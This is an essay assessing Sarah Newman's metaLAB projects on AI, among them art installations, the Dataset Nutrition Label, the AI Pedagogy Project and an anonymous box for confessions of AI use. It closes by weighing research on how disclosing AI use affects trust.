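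metaLAB could find out more without great trouble. The researchers behind *Quantum at a Music Festival* (2025) gave visitors to a pop-up exhibit a paper survey on the way in and another on the way out, and matched the two with a random code. Visitors typically spent about 20 minutes inside. The survey covered interest, attitudes, concern and how confident people felt about ideas in quantum physics. Confidence isn't knowledge, so a version for Newman's work would need at least one question with a right answer, such as how the computer chose the secret. It could add a question about values, and a follow-up some months later to ask whether the visitor had done anything, such as querying an AI tool at work.

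### Who comes and who pays

People who travel to festivals like South by Southwest or Ars Electronica are already curious about art or technology, so reaching them does little for anyone outside the debate. But metaLAB has also shown work in places people already go. *Moral Labyrinth* appeared on the Somerville Community Path, and *The Laughing Room* was in Cambridge Public Library.

The Paris survey supports that reply. Klöckner and Sommer report that at some works in public spaces or a science museum, up to 40% of respondents said they liked art only sometimes or not at all, compared with 16% overall. Moula and colleagues also found that outdoor and public programmes attracted people who had not been interested before.

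But metaLAB hasn't done this often. Its 2019 catalogue lists about 15 showings of Newman's own works, and the Somerville path is the only one outside a gallery, museum, festival, conference or university. A good location doesn't guarantee a broad audience either. Many of the people in the Paris study came across the art by chance, yet 69% of the sample had a university degree.

Sponsorship raises a different worry. *The Future of Secrets* went to Munich as part of Mercedes-Benz's "Interactive Intelligence" campaign. A carmaker benefits if people feel warmly about clever machines, and modern cars collect a lot of data about their drivers. Friends of Friends wrote that the campaign would "inspire dialogues" about how our relationships with machines will develop, which is a comfortable question for the company. It would have been less comfortable to ask what a car records about its driver and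 who else can read it, and an installation about losing control of private information was a natural place to do so. Open questions are probably easier to sponsor than accusations, because the sponsor can ask them too.

In her defence, Newman used the interview that accompanied the campaign to call for careful regulation of AI, and there is no sign that Mercedes-Benz altered the work. A car company's venue may also attract people who would never go to a media art festival. The greater risk is that artists avoid certain subjects with the next sponsor in mind, which outsiders can rarely detect. In *Decentring Ethics*, a collection of writing by artists and researchers, Bartlett, Pfefferkorn and Sunde (2025) warn of "ethics-washing" by technology companies, meaning talk about ethics that is mostly for show. In the same book, Amanda Wasielewski examines the tensions between such companies' cultural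 funding and their partnerships with artists.

Another objection is that Newman's argument turns art into a teaching aid. An installation meant to improve public understanding has to compete with a good explanatory video, which would usually convey facts better. Elam (2024), a professor of humanities at Stanford, offers an answer to this objection in *Digital Griots, Wampum Codes, and Choreo-Robotics*. She criticises technologists and philanthropists for judging social good by size, speed and scale. She also objects to treating communities as grateful recipients of digital access or technological literacy, and presents three artists of colour who treat people as producers of knowledge in their work. By her standards, a total of 55 exhibitions is not much of an achievement, and high marks in a visitor survey wouldn't be either.

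Elam is right that a work can be worth making even if nobody learns anything measurable from it. But metaLAB can't rely entirely on this argument, because it wrote that its projects "educate and empower the public", and it is fair to ask for evidence that they do.

### Art as a way of doing ethics

Bartlett and colleagues avoid that demand by making a different claim. Their "AI art as method" is about the ethical decisions artists make as they work, so it could be sound even if the public never saw the result. They borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which shapes laws and regulations, and soft ethics, which covers what people should do beyond the law. They also distinguish "know-what", or judging by fixed moral ideas, from "know-how", or responding well to the situation at hand. They think artists have a lot to offer on soft ethics and know-how. Their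 example of an early formal framework comes from the Berkman Klein Center, metaLAB's parent organization.

Two of their artists show what this means. Aarati Akkapeddi built a dataset of just over a thousand family photographs by hand and trained an image generator on it. Developers often scrape pictures from the internet without asking, but working slowly gave Akkapeddi time to think about consent and ownership. Nora Al-Badri wanted images of ancient Mesopotamian objects from five Western museums. Pfefferkorn told SLV Lab, part of State Library Victoria in Australia, that the museums required a separate form for each of about 10,000 objects, so Al-Badri took the images without permission and used them to generate new artefacts. People can argue about whether that was theft or a kind of restitution, but Al-Badri couldn't leave the question open because she had to decide whether to download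 the images.

Newman comes closest to this in metaLAB's aim of raising questions that researchers overlook. Her wider argument depends on what happens to visitors, which makes it riskier but easier to test. Bartlett told SLV Lab that academics expect a method to give repeatable results, and that hers is "a practice, not a template". She was also reluctant to say that artists produce new knowledge, and preferred to say that they point at things and tell people those things matter. That more modest claim would suit Newman's installations rather well.

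In the book's foreword, Iyad Rahwan, who combines science with art, describes his *Moral Machine* (2016), which put ethical dilemmas about self-driving cars to the public online. Like *Moral Labyrinth*, it asked questions with no agreed answer, but it went a step further by collecting the replies, which revealed deep disagreements between people around the world. Engineers and legislators can look at those results, whereas people who make up their minds about a question chalked on a path in Somerville mostly keep the answer to themselves.

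## What does she say about bias, AI literacy and honest use?

Newman also gives people facts and advice about AI. She began with bias, moved on to teaching, and most recently considered when people should admit to using AI.

### Bias and the comparison with electricity

In 2020 Newman told the Harvard Gazette that the most troubling thing then visible in AI was that machine-learning models copied social and historical biases. She didn't consider herself an alarmist, and compared AI with electricity to show that innovation often causes worry and people then work out solutions. All of this is the reporter's paraphrase, so the wording may not be hers. Her colleague Kim Albrecht agreed, and expected faults in particular applications to lead to regulation.

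Part of the comparison with electricity has held up, because governments have since begun to pass laws on AI. But it fits bias badly. A bare wire shocks whoever touches it, whereas an applicant rejected by a biased hiring system may never learn that a system was involved, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares many decisions. Electricity also stayed the same while engineers learned to handle it. By late 2026, AI agents do long tasks on their own, which almost nobody used AI for in 2020, and developers replace their models every few months. Regulators who wait for accidents may end up with rules for systems that companies have already retired. Bias is still a serious problem, but anyone ranking AI's dangers today would also have to consider deliberate misuse and the difficulty of controlling very capable systems.

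### A nutrition label for data

Two years before that interview, Newman helped design a way to make bias easier to see. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard summary of a dataset, modelled on the nutrition panel on food packets, for developers to read before they train a model. Newman was one of five authors, and three of the others share the main credit, so the paper is better evidence of what she supported than of ideas that were hers alone.

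The team reasoned that developers often notice bias only after they have built the model, when changes are expensive and the model may already have hurt someone. In the team's online survey, 47% of respondents said they analysed their data in some way before building a model, but 74% said their organisations had no explicit best practices for doing so. The survey had limited reach and leaned towards Americans and Europeans in private companies.

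For a prototype, the team used "Dollars for Docs", a database from the newsroom ProPublica. It records what drug and medical device companies paid doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. The label had seven parts, or modules, of which only the first is compulsory:

| Module | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Metadata | File format, size, licence, dates, percentage of missing cells |
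| Provenance | Where the data came from and whom to contact |
| Variables | A description of each column in words |
| Statistics | Basic figures, such as which drug appears most often |
| Pair plots | How any two columns relate, such as state and size of payment |
| Probabilistic model | Synthetic data that help with thinly covered cases, such as a rarely listed drug |
| Ground truth correlations | How the data line up with an outside source, here the 2010 US census |

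The last module is the most useful for detecting bias. It calculates how closely the payments in each zip code follow the makeup of the population there. In the prototype, payments were slightly higher in whiter zip codes and slightly lower in rural ones. If a drug company used these data to train a model that picks doctors for paid talks, the model could favour doctors in white neighbourhoods even if the data didn't include anyone's race, because the zip code would stand in for it. A developer who had read the label would at least know to check for this.

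Holland and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried the idea only on fairly small tables of data. They noted that census figures can be wrong or skewed, which would spoil the comparison. A label might also fail to prompt the right question. People in the field know that zip codes can stand in for race, but a complex model may find substitutes that nobody has thought of. If the data are secret, their owner would probably have to write the label.

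That last limit seems the most serious. Food companies print nutrition facts because a 1990 American law requires it, but the dataset label was voluntary, and the owners of the worst data have the least reason to describe it honestly. The paper also showed only that such a label could be built, not whether developers who read one make fairer models.

The Data Nutrition Project, which grew out of the work on the prototype label, issued a second version in 2020 after feedback from data scientists and dataset owners. It then designed a third version around the common situation of a data scientist looking for a dataset for a particular purpose. That was a sensible change, since data that are fine for one job can be harmful in another.

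### The AI Pedagogy Project

In early 2023 Newman noticed that her students were curious about the new AI tools, while many of their teachers were worried and confused, especially in writing-heavy subjects. In response, she led a mostly student team that developed a free website. It went online on 16 November 2023, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Harvard's metaLAB Introduces AI Pedagogy Project* (2023), and was meant mainly for university teachers in the humanities and other non-technical fields. Newman told Harvard Law School that the site should be "a starting place" for teachers to think about what their teaching is for, and she did not want to push anyone into using AI.

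AVID Open Access' *Discover the AI Pedagogy Project* explains to schoolteachers that the site's guide has three parts. The first covers basic concepts and classroom policies. The second is a seven-step tutorial with a version of ChatGPT built into the page, so teachers can try each thing as they read about it. The third collects further reading, including advice on policy and citation. Teachers can also compare the answers of different models side by side, according to the University of Maine at Presque Isle's *AI Pedagogy Project*. This quickly shows them that AI models don't all give the same answers.

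The rest of the site is a collection of assignments from teachers around the world, 16 of them at launch, searchable by subject, theme, tool and skill. Beckermann (2024), in *AI Pedagogy Project*, picked out several for schoolteachers, including "Illustrate a Hoax" and "AI Misinformation Campaign". Sebastian Rodriguez, a developer on the team, told Harvard Law School that some assignments have students enter a prompt and analyze the response, while others have them discuss AI without necessarily using it. One assignment, a class debate on the harms and benefits of generative AI in the classroom, can be held without a computer. Students in a debate also have someone to respond to them, which visitors to *Moral Labyrinth* don't.

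In "A Tale of Two Critiques", a hands-on exercise, students read a primary source and then two critiques of it, one generated by ChatGPT and one written by a human. They compare all three texts and reflect on what they found. The aim is to make them better and more confident critical readers.

Suppose a history class reads a letter from the 1830s in which a mill owner defends child labour. The students also read two critiques of it. ChatGPT's critique is that the owner appeals to the needs of poor families and never mentions injuries. A historian adds that he was writing a week before a vote in Parliament, and argues that he was really addressing its members. The students then reread the letter to check both critiques. They can confirm that it leaves out injuries, but they have to look up the date of the vote. The claim about the owner's real audience is an interpretation that the date supports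 but doesn't prove. Finally, they discuss which critique they believed before checking anything, and why.

The students in this example still have to make up their own minds, but they have a text to check their opinions against. The exercise has also aged better than a lesson designed only to catch the model's mistakes would have. In 2023, a teacher could reasonably expect ChatGPT to write the weaker critique. Today's models may well write the better one, and a class that discovers this can discuss the harder question of why anyone should still learn to write critiques.

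Teachers have used the material. An assignment at the American University in Cairo has students read about AI literacy, listen to a podcast, write a reflection, and then choose an activity from the site to present in class or on video. This assignment is not a sign of wide reach, because the project already had a link to the university. Maha Bali, who works there, led an online workshop with Newman in February 2024. The workshop had a waiting list, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Pedagogy Workshop* (2024), but neither that nor the assignment shows what students learned.

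### Why start with the humanities?

One of Newman's reasons is that teachers in these subjects told her they felt unprepared. metaLAB's *AI Pedagogy Project*, the group's own statement of its aims, also cites a concern that the gap between technical and non-technical fields could grow.

Her other reason is that the humanities can contribute to our understanding of AI in return. She told Harvard Law School that she wanted to examine "what history can teach us about AI" as well as what AI can teach us about history. Philosophers can ask what kind of future people want and who gets to create it. Law interests her because AI is changing how lawyers work, while the law is one of the few means of limiting AI. In the launch announcement she also mentioned the ability to "interrogate and invent metaphors". This matters because people who call a chatbot an assistant will expect different things of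 it from people who call it autocomplete.

The case is good but incomplete. A literature class could discuss fairness for a whole term without discovering that payments to doctors follow the racial makeup of zip codes. Finding that pattern took statistics, which can't settle whether it is unjust. Newman's work on the label suggests that she knows this. The teaching site is also mostly about chatbots and image generators, whereas much of the bias that troubled her in 2020 is in systems that score and sort people. According to the Berkman Klein Center, a speaker on a 2024 panel that she joined, apparently Newman herself, said that teachers who talk about AI usually mean generative AI, but that we need to be critical of the older uses too.

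She wants any classroom use of AI to include "a critical lens" that considers bias, the working conditions of the people who help to train and tune the models, environmental impact, media manipulation and "other potential harms". That is a lot for one lesson, and the list makes more sense as a plan for a whole course. "A Tale of Two Critiques", for example, could easily cover bias by asking whose point of view the AI's critique leaves out, but it has no natural connection with electricity use or wages. Even the site's starter page was uneven at first. Daniel Stanford, who wrote the misinformation assignment, praised the page in a review on downes.ca for covering bias, accuracy and copyright, but noted that it dealt with environmental harm only briefly.

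### A summit for everyone else

Teachers pass on what they learn only to people in school, but in August 2025 the AI Pedagogy Project and the Data Nutrition Project held a free two-day online event for the general public. Its aim was to help everyone "better understand and participate in the direction of AI", according to metaLAB's *Public AI Summit* (2025).

The first day was for talks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was to explain what AI is in a talk called "AI as Normal Technology", a title similar in spirit to Newman's electricity comparison. Kathy Pham of Harvard addressed how AI affects us, and Bali and Anna Mills used education as a case study of what people can do about it. The second day was for small workshops. *This Week* (2025), a notice for the open education community, lists dataset transparency, the work of labelling training data, AI policies and personal relationships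 with AI among the workshop topics.

This was the Newman project aimed most directly at the public she says experts have left out. It was free, and people didn't need to live near a gallery. But the programme was better suited to helping people understand the issues than to giving them a say. People who came away with a firm view on how companies should use their data would still have had to find a company or an official willing to listen.

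Newman prefers questions to answers, but these projects explain how chatbots work and recommend ways to use them, for example in a tutorial on "dos and don'ts." They mostly complete her approach. Her installations were weakest where a question had a factual answer that visitors never learned, and the guide supplies answers of that kind. The assignments then return to open questions. Newman has not said that open questions proved insufficient, but the site puts its explanations first, which suggests that people discuss AI better once they know roughly what it does.

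### The AI secrets box

Newman's latest project collects secrets, as *The Future of Secrets* did. At conferences and other events in 2026, she has put out a wooden box and invited people to write down anonymously how they use AI. One person confessed to using it to write a speech on a topic they didn't "have a clue about". Another was using it to write official policy language "without necessarily disclosing".

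"People don't know what the rules are," Newman told the Harvard Gazette, referring both to which uses of AI are acceptable and to when people should mention them. She expects clearer norms in the coming months and years, but thinks people should reflect on their own use and "then help shape the norms we want to see". She has a love-hate relationship with AI herself and thinks people should be curious about such mixed feelings. Above all, she thinks they "shouldn't feel a need to lie".

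This project was Olivia Tai's idea, and her remark about people shaming each other relates to it. She added, "We stop hiding when we feel some acceptance, understanding, and recognition from others."

In April 2026 Newman moderated a public discussion on the same theme. The invitation, metaLAB's *AI & Tell* (2026), suggested that AI is probably all right for recommendation letters but probably not for wedding vows. It also said that agreement on norms might be "either unrealistic or unimportant". Newman's later remarks to the Gazette suggest that she thinks agreement matters.

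The two confessions show why a single rule would be hard to write. An audience assumes that a speaker knows the subject, so the first person misled people, as they could have done with a human ghostwriter. Readers of a policy mainly need to know that someone responsible has checked it, and if so, they may not care who or what wrote the first draft. With wedding vows, the effort is much of the point. So whether people should mention using AI depends on what the other person is relying on. Not mentioning something is also different from lying, and a good norm wouldn't require people to disclose a spelling check.

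### What honesty costs

Newman hopes that people won't need to lie, but some evidence suggests that admitting to AI use makes others trust them less. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied the effects of disclosing AI use in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, covering situations from marking students' work to writing a job application. In the university's account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Ober (2025) reports that trust fell every time. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with the grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

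Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. It fell even among participants who knew AI well and used it often. But it fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use.

Similarly, in a preregistered experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a clear "AI penalty" for messages that AI had written or helped to write. But the penalty may depend on how people disclose AI use. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) varied how much detail news readers got about AI's part in an article, and trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed. This is partly bad news for honesty, because the short labels that didn't reduce trust also tell readers less. As the Gazette pointed out, "AI-assisted" could mean a quick search for sources or something close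 to a rewrite.

A little arithmetic shows why people are tempted to hide their AI use. Suppose a designer loses 20 points of a client's trust by admitting to AI use, and 40 by being caught hiding it. The second number is invented, since the Arizona account reports only that exposure is worse. The expected loss from keeping quiet is 40 points multiplied by the chance of discovery, so silence is the better bet whenever that chance is below 50%. It is often much lower, because institutions find it very hard to tell AI text from human text. If attitudes changed and an admission lost the designer only 4 points, silence would be the better bet only when the chance of discovery was below 10%. This calculation ignores conscience, which is probably why many people disclose anyway, even though they lose trust by doing so.

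Newman's box avoids this problem by being anonymous. Because people can confess without facing consequences, the box is a good way to find out what they are hiding, but their confessions are weak evidence of whether they would say the same thing under their own names.

The experiments are less damaging to her view about norms, and may even support it. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann studied why trust falls by analysing written interviews, then running and repeating an experiment with invented workplace scenarios. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, then made the person seem less committed to the job and then less authentic, which lowered trust. If trust falls because AI use seems unusual, the effect should weaken as AI use becomes ordinary. That is close to what Newman means by "normalizing appropriate, responsible AI use", and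 the Arizona researchers likewise advise workplaces to treat AI use as normal and legitimate.

Schilke and Reimann don't know whether the loss of trust from disclosing AI use will fade, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*. There are two reasons to doubt that it will. Frequent users of AI presumably find it ordinary already, yet they also trusted people less for disclosing it. And some of the lost trust may be deserved, since a client who is paying for a designer's own ideas has a fair complaint if AI came up with most of them.

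So Newman is probably right that the norms need to be shaped deliberately. An appeal to honesty won't be enough, because when disclosure is voluntary, honest people are trusted less while everyone else keeps quiet. A rule for a whole class or office would at least stop singling out honest people, though it would need a way to catch those who ignored it. In 2023, metaLAB staff and Harvard students made an early attempt to shape these norms by drafting a code of conduct for AI at the university.

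Teachers, the main audience for Newman's website, will have to deal with this sooner than most. Leah Plunkett, a Harvard law lecturer who works with schools, told the Gazette that teenagers are quick to notice when adults use AI that teenagers aren't allowed to use. She thinks different roles can justify different tools, but that it is hard to convince students of this. A teacher who uses AI to mark essays that students had to write without it should probably explain why before the students find out.
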